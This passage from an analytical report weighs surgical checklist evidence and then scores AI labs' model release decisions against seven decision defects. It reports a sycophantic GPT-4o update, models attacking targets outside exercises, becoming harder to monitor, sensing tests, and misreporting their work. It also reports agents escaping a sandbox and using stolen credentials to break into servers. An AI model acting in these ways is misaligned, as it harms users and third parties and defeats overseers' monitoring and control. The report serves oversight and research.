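This was a before-and-after study without comparison hospitals, so anything else that improved during the year would have made the checklist look more effective. Staff also knew that researchers were watching them. The drop in deaths, from about 56 to about 32, is statistically significant but too small to measure the benefit precisely.

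The study's own process measure gives another reason for caution. Haynes and colleagues tracked six basic safety steps, and the share of patients who received all six rose from 34 to 57 per cent. Suppose that the whole fall in deaths had come from those additional patients. Their risk would have had to fall by

0.7 / 0.23 ≈ 3 percentage points

which is twice the average risk of death before the checklist. The checklist may have helped in other ways, for instance by making nurses readier to speak up, and patients who still missed one step may have gained others. But the six steps alone are unlikely to have halved the death rate.

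A much larger test took place in Ontario, which in 2010 began requiring hospitals to report publicly on their use of surgical checklists. David Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared outcomes at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after adoption, with more than 100,000 operations in each period. The adjusted death rate fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, and the complication rate from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent. Neither change was statistically significant.

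Ontario's result rules out a halving of deaths, at least in hospitals like these, but it leaves room for a smaller, useful benefit. The odds of death were 0.91 times the odds before the checklist, with a 95 per cent range from 0.80 to 1.03. A checklist that cut deaths by a tenth would be well worth a few minutes per operation. Ontario's patients also had a lower risk to begin with, and some hospitals may already have been taking most of the checklist's steps.

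Studies with comparison groups have been more favourable. In the Netherlands, de Vries and colleagues (2010) tested a longer checklist that followed patients from admission to discharge. Deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent in six hospitals that adopted it, while outcomes hardly changed in five that did not. Haugen and colleagues (2015) ran a randomised trial in two Norwegian hospitals, where surgical departments adopted the WHO checklist one at a time in random order. Complications fell from 19.9 to 11.5 per cent of operations. Deaths also fell, but the drop across the two hospitals combined was not statistically significant.

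In a 2018 meta-analysis, Abbott and colleagues estimated that the odds of death were about 25 per cent lower with a checklist. Most of the studies they included were not randomised, and the results varied widely. The dispute continued in 2019, when Urbach and Haynes took opposite sides in a *BMJ* debate over whether enthusiasts had oversold the checklist.

### A step recorded and a step carried out

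Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly every operation. In an editorial published with the study, the surgeon Lucian Leape suggested that it had probably failed to reduce deaths because many teams were not really using it. Hospitals had to report compliance, and ticking a box is easier than getting a busy team to stop and talk.

Hospital records can greatly overstate how much of a surgical checklist teams complete. Levy and colleagues (2012) watched 142 operations at a children's hospital in Houston, where records showed full compliance with the part of the checklist that comes before the first cut. The observers saw no team complete every item, and teams carried out an average of 4 of the 13. A researcher who relied on the records would have found no variation in process, and so could not have detected any relationship between process and outcomes.

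Poor compliance could easily hide a real benefit. If a checklist done properly prevented 30 per cent of deaths, and teams did it properly in a third of the operations they recorded as compliant, deaths would fall by 10 per cent. Ontario's central estimate is a fall of about that size, but it is also compatible with the checklist having no effect.

Leape's explanation needs independent evidence of how well hospitals used the checklist. If people infer poor use from a death rate that did not fall, no result could count against checklists. The evidence has to come from observers or recordings, and whoever scores it should not know how the patients fared.

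Even an accurate record of compliance can be misleading. Van Klei and colleagues (2012) studied more than 25,000 operations at a Dutch university hospital. Patients whose teams completed the checklist had less than half the odds of death of patients treated before it was introduced, while patients whose teams completed only part of it did no better than those earlier patients. But teams are more likely to skip items in an emergency, when the patient is already in greater danger, which makes a completed checklist look more protective than it is. Haugen's trial avoids much of this problem because departments started using the checklist at randomly assigned times.

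### Applying this to one-off releases

An organisation that launches a new aircraft, chemical plant or AI model also works to a timetable, as NASA did before the Challenger launch. Outsiders may be able to find out when managers set the date, whether the safety tests had finished by then, and whether the date moved after a bad result. These facts are as resistant to hindsight as an FDA approval date, but they are harder to interpret. Congress set the FDA's deadlines, while a company usually chooses its own and can postpone a product it is worried about. A launch tied to a trade fair or the end of a financial quarter is closer to the December comparison, because the date doesn't depend on how risky the product is.

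Studies of AI releases would have less statistical power than the medical studies. Researchers have argued for years over whether approval deadlines matter, even with data on more than 200 drugs and the ability to compare drugs for the same disease. An AI company may make a dozen major releases in a decade, each unlike the last. Medicine also has channels through which doctors, patients and manufacturers report harm to a regulator. If only the company that released a product hears complaints about it, its record may look clean only because nobody else was recording harm.

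Checklists suit some parts of a release better than others. Surgeons know they might operate on the wrong side of the body, and they can rule that out in seconds. A one-off release may fail in a way nobody has seen before, and an item such as "consider new risks" is easy to tick without much thought. But some omissions recur with any product. Managers can forget to decide who has the authority to stop a launch, or to plan how to withdraw the product.

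For those steps, a signature is weak evidence. A record of what changed because of the review is better, as is a test report that predates the decision, especially if it specifies the result that would have stopped the release. If a committee has approved fifty releases without altering any of them, the signed forms would look the same whether the products were all sound or the committee was a formality.

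## What the public record shows about AI release decisions

AI companies publish very little about the meetings in which they decide to release models, although they publish a great deal about what the models can do. Outsiders have to reconstruct the decisions from published policies, test reports, news stories and the companies' own explanations. These sources are enough to identify some of the seven defects in a few decisions, but they leave open many questions that a historian could answer about a presidential crisis.

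### Who decides

In late 2026, a release decision at a leading company starts with tests of what the model can do, how it behaves, and how easily users can bypass its safeguards. Staff compare the results with the company's safety framework. An internal group reviews the evidence, executives make the decision, and a board committee may oversee them.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines "High" and "Critical" levels of dangerous capability, which require increasingly strong safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), a model goes through three stages, with a safety review before each move to the next: research in sealed-off computer systems, use by OpenAI's employees, and release to outsiders. OpenAI adds that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review the resulting judgements and that the board's Safety and Security Committee may oversee them. This wording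 leaves it unclear which decisions must go to either body.

The group's advice is not binding. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter controls on AI, recommends in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) that OpenAI's leaders lose the power to override it. Somebody has to make the final choice, and advisers can be wrong, so that power isn't a defect in itself. The danger is that an objection never reaches the top decision-makers, as Thiokol's didn't before the Challenger launch. Requiring executives to show the board committee every objection they overruled would remove much of that danger, even if they kept the final say.

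Authority is less clear elsewhere. The index concluded that outsiders could not tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a deployment independently of the company's executives. It found no procedure at xAI linking dangerous test results to deployment decisions. It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels.

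Seven reviewers graded nine companies for the index, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. For governance and accountability, Anthropic got a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and Alibaba Cloud a D−, while xAI, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Three of the four indicators behind these grades concern whistleblowing and the fourth concerns the company's structure and mandate, so the grades don't measure the quality of release decisions. The reviewers also knew which company they were grading, so its general reputation may have influenced their grading.

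Safety frameworks are a more direct source, but they contain promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored what twelve of them commit each company to do, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company may not do what it has committed to, as the hospitals that recorded unfinished surgical checklists showed.

Companies also rewrite their frameworks. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was revising the Preparedness Framework as its models reached thresholds it had first written in 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. There are good reasons to update a policy that predates the models it covers, but a company that revises a threshold just as a model reaches it could also be lowering its standard. Outsiders can check this only by comparing each decision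 with the version of the framework in force at the time.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week later, gives an unusually frank account of how this happened.

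The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One of them trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests looked good. Users also seemed to like the update in an A/B test, which compares the reactions of people given the new version with those of other users. But some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

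OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its pre-launch tests measured it. The data were favourable and a few testers were uneasy, and the company chose to launch. By Sunday 27 April it had seen enough to change its mind. It adjusted the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

The missing test is a clear case of poor information search, since OpenAI knew of the risk and could have measured it. There is also good evidence of an incomplete survey of objectives. OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, but its review process did not treat sycophancy as a reason to block a launch. The company also admitted that it had not focused on how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

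Biased processing of information is harder to establish. OpenAI trusted favourable reactions from many users over a vague unfavourable impression from a few expert testers, but the users' reactions would normally be the stronger evidence anyway. A better test of bias would be a launch in which users disliked a model and expert testers were happy with it. If OpenAI sided with the testers, it would look as if the company believed whichever evidence favoured launching.

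OpenAI's explanation also came after the failure, when the testers' warning was bound to look more important. The company had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, but it described testers' doubts about only one. If testers had felt equally uneasy about the updates that caused no trouble, their unease was a poor predictor of failure. Janis's collection of fiascoes has the same weakness, as will any study of AI releases that relies on companies' apologies.

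OpenAI's account is most believable where it embarrasses the company, which had no obvious reason to claim falsely that a test was missing. A bigger problem is that OpenAI did not say who made the decision, or whether anyone suggested waiting a few days to find out what was bothering the testers.

An older dispute about GPT-4o concerned the time allowed for safety tests. In July 2024, *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had fitted tests of the original model into about a week before its launch that May, and had planned a launch party before knowing the results. OpenAI replied that the launch had been stressful for its staff but that it had not cut corners. The report is a reason to ask whether managers fix a date before the tests are done, but it is weak evidence about the company's procedures two years later. In 2026, OpenAI moved release dates at least twice because of safety concerns.

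### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It was the first model the company had placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity, meaning it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks to strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI also limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers at first.

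The company had substantial evidence in favour of releasing Astra. In a test of attempts to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Another test gave the models very hard tasks alongside a tempting target they had no permission to attack. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the target 56 per cent of the time, and Astra never did.

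OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanied the release, contains the unfavourable evidence. Astra was less "monitorable" than earlier models, meaning that someone reading its written reasoning was less likely to notice misbehaviour. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Astra on difficult simulated cybersecurity exercises. When the instructions did not specify whether Astra could use the internet, it attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled this out more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500.

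OpenAI said it went ahead because its alignment tests showed that Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect safety restrictions. But those tests may be less informative than they look. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator with three days' access to the model, found that Astra often mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test, in up to half of samples at the highest setting. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour under those conditions were not substantial evidence either way. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* also reports the UK institute's finding that Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out the simulated attacks.

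OpenAI published most of these results itself, but outsiders cannot see how it weighed them. It might have had good reasons to trust its own tests more than a three-day evaluation, or it might have accepted the reassuring results more readily because it wanted to launch.

Four weeks later, on 28 September, the company shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised tasks and for telling users what it had done. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which OpenAI did not name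 publicly. Mint adds that the model was less likely to give up on difficult tasks, so the company faced a trade-off between persistence and staying within limits.

The table gives a reading of all three OpenAI decisions. "Absent" means there is published evidence that the company did most of the task, and "unknown" means there is too little evidence to judge.

| Defect | GPT-4o update, released | GPT-6 Astra, released | GPT-6.1 Astra, shelved |
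|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete survey of alternatives | Unknown: OpenAI mentions only launching or withholding | Absent: it also used delay and restricted access | Unknown |
| Incomplete survey of objectives | Present: sycophancy could not block a launch | Absent: tests covered misuse, unauthorised actions, teenage users and needless refusals | Unknown: only one trade-off is public |
| Unexamined risks of the preferred choice | Present: no test followed up the testers' unease | Absent: OpenAI investigated the loss of monitorability | Absent: poor results reopened the plan to release |
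| Rejected options not reconsidered | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Poor information search | Present: no test for sycophancy | Partly present: outside testers had little time | Unknown |
| Biased processing of information | Unknown | Unknown | Absent: unfavourable results changed the decision |
| No contingency plans | Absent: the old version was available and OpenAI restored it | Absent: monitors can stop a task in progress | Unknown |

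Some of these entries are debatable. Astra is marked for poor information search mainly because of the outside tests. The UK institute ran out of time to study how monitorable the model was during long tasks, a question closely related to the main weakness that OpenAI had decided to accept. OpenAI had itself studied the question, so a more generous coder might mark this defect absent.

Five of the seven entries for GPT-6.1 Astra are unknown, even though shelving it looks like the more cautious decision. OpenAI published a long report on the model it released but only a few remarks about Astra, which it held back. A study that used only system cards would leave out every withheld model, much as studies of approved drugs leave out the ones regulators rejected.

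Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra shows that an unfavourable test result could change OpenAI's plans, even on the eve of its annual developer conference, but it doesn't prove that the process was good. OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on the market, so it had less to lose by waiting than it would have had a year earlier. It was also under heavy scrutiny after a summer of security incidents, and its chief executive had just backed calls for slower development. A company might withhold a model to protect its reputation, or because of a badly designed test. Nobody will find out how much harm GPT-6.1 Astra would have done, so there is no outcome to compare with the process.

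### Comparing each model with the last

OpenAI often described these models as better or worse than their predecessors. Such comparisons are informative, but the Challenger case shows the risk of starting each review from what the last one accepted. In September, OpenAI said it would not accept further losses of monitorability "beyond a limit", which it did not specify, unless it found new ways to demonstrate that its models were aligned.

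In November the company released GPT-6.2 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its findings that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was harder to monitor in some tests. It was also more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. The company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because that model reported inaccurately.

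The problem may have been much milder in GPT-6.2 Astra, in which case the two decisions are consistent. Or OpenAI may have become more tolerant of it. Outsiders cannot tell which happened without a published threshold, or at least scores for both models on the same test.

Published evidence can change after a release. Six days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI edited the system card to add a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable. OpenAI's release-day summary, *Safety overview* (2026), has no such warning beside its claim that Astra was better aligned. OpenAI also published two figures for how often GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in tests based on the same earlier incident: 56 per cent on 1 September, and 48 per cent two days later in the launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. The figures may come from different versions of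 the test. A coder needs copies of these documents saved on the day of the decision to know what the company believed when it made it.

### Anthropic and Google

Less information is public about the other leading companies. Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model in 2026 because of its cybersecurity capabilities. The Future of Life Institute reports that Mythos found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in nearly every major operating system and browser, and could write working attacks for as little as 50 dollars each. In June, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards. Within days, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security.

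Two of the seven defects appear to be absent from the Mythos decision. Anthropic found an option between full release and none, and it acted on the risks its tests had revealed. We can't tell whether the other five were present, because the published facts cover the model's abilities and not Anthropic's deliberations.

The suspension of Fable 5 is also hard to count as an outcome. Officials considered the release too risky, but it may not have harmed anybody. They might have been overcautious, or they might have known something Anthropic did not. If researchers count government orders as failures, they will partly be measuring how strict the government was.

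Google's best-documented reversal came in February 2024, when it stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating images of people, about three weeks after introducing the feature, because some pictures of historical figures were wildly inaccurate. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice-president, explained in a company blog post that Google had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Google had not examined this risk of its preferred choice. It did have some provision for failure, since it could switch off one function and leave the rest running.

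Raghavan's explanation is little help in assessing the other five defects. He described what was wrong with the system, but not who approved it, what the testers had found, or whether anyone had objected. OpenAI at least disclosed that some people had doubts about the GPT-4o update. A ranking based on admitted defects would therefore rate OpenAI's process as worse because OpenAI was more candid, and would favour companies that disclose less.

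### Whether staff can safely object

In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR, an independent evaluator that investigated one of OpenAI's security incidents. In posts quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that managers told him he was losing his job over how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. He believed the real reason was that he had warned for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor its models.

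Balesni said the company had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that the researchers' letter said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Wang wrote that remaining employees would conclude they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders.

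OpenAI disputes this. Its research leaders said in a statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that a thorough investigation had found clear violations of its policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers' letter described. They said the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, encouraged critical debate, and was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors.

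Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published the findings of its investigation. The researchers' earlier conduct fits both. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that all three had publicly criticised AI development while working there. Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and glad that he was allowed to say so. The three had until then kept their jobs despite such criticism, which supports the company's account. But OpenAI also fired them soon after they voiced it, as one would expect if the company had run out of patience.

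What the remaining staff believe may affect the quality of later decisions as much as the true reason does. Even if OpenAI had excellent grounds that it cannot disclose, a tester with doubts about the next model might keep quiet. The tester would be silent out of fear, whereas groupthink in Janis's sense leads people to talk themselves out of their doubts. The resulting defects could be the same, because an executive cannot examine a risk he never hears about.

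The dismissals came after the September decisions, so they cannot explain them. Any effect they had should appear later, for example in fewer written objections or fewer contacts between staff and outside evaluators. OpenAI could count both, but it has not published such figures. In April 2025, testers did voice their unease and the company overruled them, so making it safe to object does not ensure that anyone will act on the objection.

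Fear of speaking up is a question for Meta as well as OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute considered Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable, but found that the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways.

### Promised changes, and harm before release

After withdrawing the GPT-4o update in 2025, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when users liked the model. Its reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra are consistent with that promise. By November 2026, OpenAI said it also required stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training and had introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had called them an "aspirational north star",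 so the early ones may fall well short of what an aircraft maker would have to produce.

A safety case could reduce several defects because its author has to state the risks and the evidence in one place. It could also make biased processing harder to spot if a team that wants to launch writes the argument and nobody is assigned to challenge it.

Many of these changes apply to training and internal use, because some of the worst incidents of 2026 happened before any release decision. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while looking for information they needed for a task. Anthropic then found that its own models had broken into real systems during evaluations. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face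 break-in, but the agents were running without them, so even a perfect process for deciding on releases would have made no difference.

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the break-in and tightened its controls, but on 20 September a research model in training got round a restriction on internet access and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. In August, the company had said that it aimed to raise alerts within 30 minutes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. The alert met this target, but most of the delay came afterwards, which points to a gap in contingency planning.

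The decisions that mattered in these incidents were whether to start a training run, what tools to give the model, and who could stop it. In July, the Future of Life Institute urged OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal use before giving staff broad access to a model. By September, OpenAI had begun requiring Astra-based models to pass alignment tests before such access. Companies presumably make these internal decisions far more often than they release major models, so researchers could have many more cases to study. But the public usually learns about such a decision only after something has gone wrong.

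## How the criteria could be scored and tested on AI releases

Ten of the 21 entries for OpenAI's three release decisions were "unknown". Even with every entry known, three decisions would be too few to show whether the seven defects predict trouble. To test this, researchers would have to score many releases by the same rules, using documents from before each decision, and then wait to see what happened.

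### Seven questions about a release

The scoring sheet below turns each defect into a question about dated documents, because coders are more likely to agree on whether a document exists, what it covers and when it was written than on whether a company deliberated carefully.

| Defect | Question for the coder | Evidence that the defect is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete survey of alternatives | Did anyone analyse a delayed or restricted release in writing before the choice? | An options paper that gives the case for and against at least one alternative |
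| Incomplete survey of objectives | Did the company settle which kinds of problem could block the release? | A list that predates the final tests and covers harm to users and to other people |
| Unexamined risks of the preferred choice | When a test or a tester revealed a problem, did anyone follow it up before the launch? | A follow-up report, or a written reason for leaving the problem alone |
| Rejected options not reconsidered | After the last important test result, did decision-makers look again at the options they had dropped? | Minutes or messages that compare the options in light of that result |
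| Poor information search | Did the company test for each serious risk it had identified? | Test reports that predate the decision, with reasons for any gaps |
| Biased processing of information | Did good and bad results have to meet the same standard? | Pass marks that predate the tests, and equal checking of welcome and unwelcome results |
| No contingency plans | Did the company have a plan for restricting or withdrawing the model? | A named person with authority to act, the signs that would trigger action, and a trial run |

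A company can pass all seven items and still choose to launch. The first question is only whether it considered waiting. A single page might be enough for a minor update. A coder should not penalise a company for skipping a test that could not have changed the decision, if someone recorded that reason at the time.

The question about testing needs technical judgement because some tests provide much stronger evidence than others. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report on developers' practices from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes three methods. The simplest compares a new model's benchmark scores with those of a model the company already considers safe. A bottleneck assessment checks whether the model can supply skills that attackers usually lack, such as those needed for laboratory work on a biological weapon. In a threat simulation, novices attempt the main steps of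 a mock attack with and without the model's help.

If a new model scores higher than its predecessor, that comparison alone cannot show that the new model is safe, so a coder should look for one of the more demanding tests. A low score also needs checking, because the model may have refused the questions or deliberately underperformed. The coder should also find out which earlier model the company first judged safe, and why. Otherwise the standard could slip from one release to the next, as NASA's did before the Challenger launch.

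### Evidence, coders and timing

The best evidence is the documents the decision-makers had in front of them: test reports, options papers, written objections and minutes. System cards are weaker because companies write them for publication, and an apology after a failed launch is weaker still. A coder can use an apology to learn that a document exists, but should then score the document itself.

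Coders should record missing evidence as "unknown", because if they counted every gap as a defect, they would mostly be measuring how much a company discloses. But under this rule, a company that kept no records would escape a bad score. Researchers can therefore analyse the results twice, once leaving out the unknown items and once counting them as defects. If the two analyses disagree, the records are too poor to settle the question.

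Two people should score each release independently, and neither should have worked on the model or hold shares in the company. The Frontier Model Forum recommends a similar separation between a company's own assessors and its developers. An AI model could help search thousands of pages of internal messages, but people shouldn't rely on it alone to score its maker's decisions.

Coders should finalise their scores before anyone knows the outcome. Historians of the missile crisis could not do this, but AI researchers can, because companies keep releasing new models. They may have to work fast, since OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update within days. Coders with access to the company could finish before the launch, while outsiders would have to work from copies of documents saved on launch day.

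To prevent later changes, the coders could deposit their scores with a third party or publish a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that would no longer match the file if anyone altered a score. People who have not seen the scores should then judge the outcomes. This protects the scores from outcome bias and keeps them from influencing how the outcomes are judged.

### What counts as a bad outcome

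Researchers also have to define failure in advance, or they could pick whichever measure fit the scores. A release could reasonably count as a failure if, within 180 days, the company withdraws or restricts the model because of its behaviour, the model is involved in a serious incident, or outsiders defeat a safeguard that the company relied on when it decided to launch.

Legal definitions of a serious incident are too narrow to use alone. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, defines four kinds of "critical safety incident" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Two require death or bodily injury, one from tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and the other from loss of control of a model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or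 destroy over a billion dollars' worth of property. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round the company's controls, outside a test, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Forty releases might produce none of these incidents. The sycophantic GPT-4o update would not have qualified, based on what OpenAI has published about it.

Withdrawals are also an awkward measure because they count against a company that has a good contingency plan and quickly withdraws a faulty model, but not against one that ignores the same fault. The people judging outcomes should therefore also count any fault that meets a set level of severity, whatever the company does about it.

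The number of safeguard failures found in a model depends partly on how hard people look for them. A model with hundreds of millions of users will attract more attempts than an obscure one. To make the comparison fair, the same outside team could spend a fixed number of hours trying to get past each model's safeguards. Models that a company shelves are never released and so have no outcome to measure. Researchers should score the decisions to shelve them but leave those decisions out of this part of the analysis.

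### Forty invented releases

Suppose two coders have scored 40 releases for whether each company failed to survey its alternatives. They agree that this defect was present in 12 releases and absent in 20, and they disagree about the other eight.

| | Coder B: present | Coder B: absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: present | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| Coder A: absent | 4 | 20 | 24 |
| Total | 16 | 24 | 40 |

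They agree on 32 of 40 releases, or 80 per cent, but some of that agreement would occur by luck. Each coder finds the defect in 40 per cent of releases. If they were marking at random at those rates, both would mark it present 16 per cent of the time (0.4 × 0.4) and absent 36 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6), which makes 52 per cent agreement. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of inter-rater reliability, is the agreement beyond chance as a fraction of the most there could be:

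(0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.58

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By a common rule of thumb, 0.58 is moderate agreement. That is good enough for a first study, but the coders should review the eight disputed cases and tighten the wording of the criteria before scoring more releases.

The percentage of agreement can be misleading when a defect is rare. If the coders had agreed that 2 releases had the defect and 30 did not, and each coder had again marked it alone in 4 others, they would still agree 80 per cent of the time, but kappa would be only about 0.22. A study should therefore publish each coder's marks. The Future of Life Institute publishes the averages of its seven reviewers' grades of AI companies but keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate how far the reviewers agreed.

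Suppose a third coder settles the disagreements on all seven items. The researchers then rank the releases by number of defects, split them in half, and wait 180 days.

| | Went badly | Did not go badly | Share that went badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 releases with few defects | 2 | 18 | 10% |
| 20 releases with many defects | 6 | 14 | 30% |

The risk is three times as high in the group with many defects. Fisher's exact test calculates how often a difference at least this large would occur if the eight bad outcomes were assigned at random among the 40 releases. The group with few defects would get exactly two of the eight in 9.6 per cent of assignments, one in 2.0 per cent and none in 0.2 per cent, or 11.8 per cent altogether. A two-sided test also counts equally lopsided results in the opposite direction, which doubles the figure to a p-value of about 0.24.

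If defects had no connection with outcomes, a gap at least this wide would still appear in nearly one study in four. The result is weak evidence of a link and even weaker evidence against one. The 95 per cent range for the difference in risk runs from about 4 percentage points lower with defects to 44 points higher. A study would need about 62 releases in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference between a 10 per cent risk and a 30 per cent risk.

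The Brier score measures how useful the scores would be to a forecaster. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened, where a bad outcome counts as 1 and anything else as 0. Lower is better. A forecaster who knows only that 8 of the 40 releases went badly would give each of them a 20 per cent chance, and score

(8 × 0.8² + 32 × 0.2²) / 40 = 0.16

A forecaster who also knows which group each release belongs to would say 10 per cent for one group and 30 per cent for the other:

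(2 × 0.9² + 18 × 0.1² + 6 × 0.7² + 14 × 0.3²) / 40 = 0.15

The improvement is small because most of the uncertainty remains. Even with many defects, 70 per cent of releases do not go badly. Both forecasters also score better than they should, because they use rates from the same releases they are trying to predict. If they forecast each release using only the other 39, the scores would be about 0.168 and 0.166, and the improvement would nearly disappear.

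A board might still find the difference between 10 and 30 per cent worth acting on, but only if removing the defects would also remove the extra risk. A forecasting study cannot show whether it would.

### What companies now have to record

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its heaviest duties apply to companies with more than 500 million dollars in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a justification within 30 days if they change it materially. By the time they release a model, they must also publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. They can be fined up to a million dollars for a violation.

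New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), closely follows California's law. The clearest difference is that companies must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours in New York and within 15 days in California. Both laws also require large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

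The records that these two laws require would answer some of the seven questions much better than others.

| Defect | What the two laws require |
|---|---|
| Incomplete survey of alternatives | Nothing on the options a company considered |
| Incomplete survey of objectives | Thresholds for catastrophic risk, but not for lesser harms such as sycophancy |
| Unexamined risks of the preferred choice | Summaries of risk assessments, and an account of how the company reviews them when deciding to deploy |
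| Rejected options not reconsidered | Nothing |
| Poor information search | Summaries of results and the extent of outside evaluation |
| Biased processing of information | Published thresholds, which a coder can compare with the results |
| No contingency plans | An account of how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents |

Neither law's transparency rules require a company to take minutes, so it could comply fully without recording whether anyone proposed a delay or who objected to the launch. If it removes trade secrets or other sensitive details from a published document, it must keep the full version for five years.

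The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show they comply with binding duties under the EU's AI Act. Regulators could enforce those duties from August 2026 for new models and a year later for existing ones, Hill (2025) reported in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories must keep their documentation on each model for at least ten years and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that they must also go through a full risk management process before major deployment decisions, including significant updates.

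The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) comes closer to the scoring sheet than either state law does. Its safety chapter asks companies to explain to the AI Office why they consider a model's risks acceptable, under what conditions the risks would stop being acceptable, and how they decided to proceed. In many cases, it also commits them to using state-of-the-art methods, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. That gives a coder some basis for judging the search for information. But an explanation of why a company went ahead is still likely to cover the chosen option in more detail than the rejected ones.

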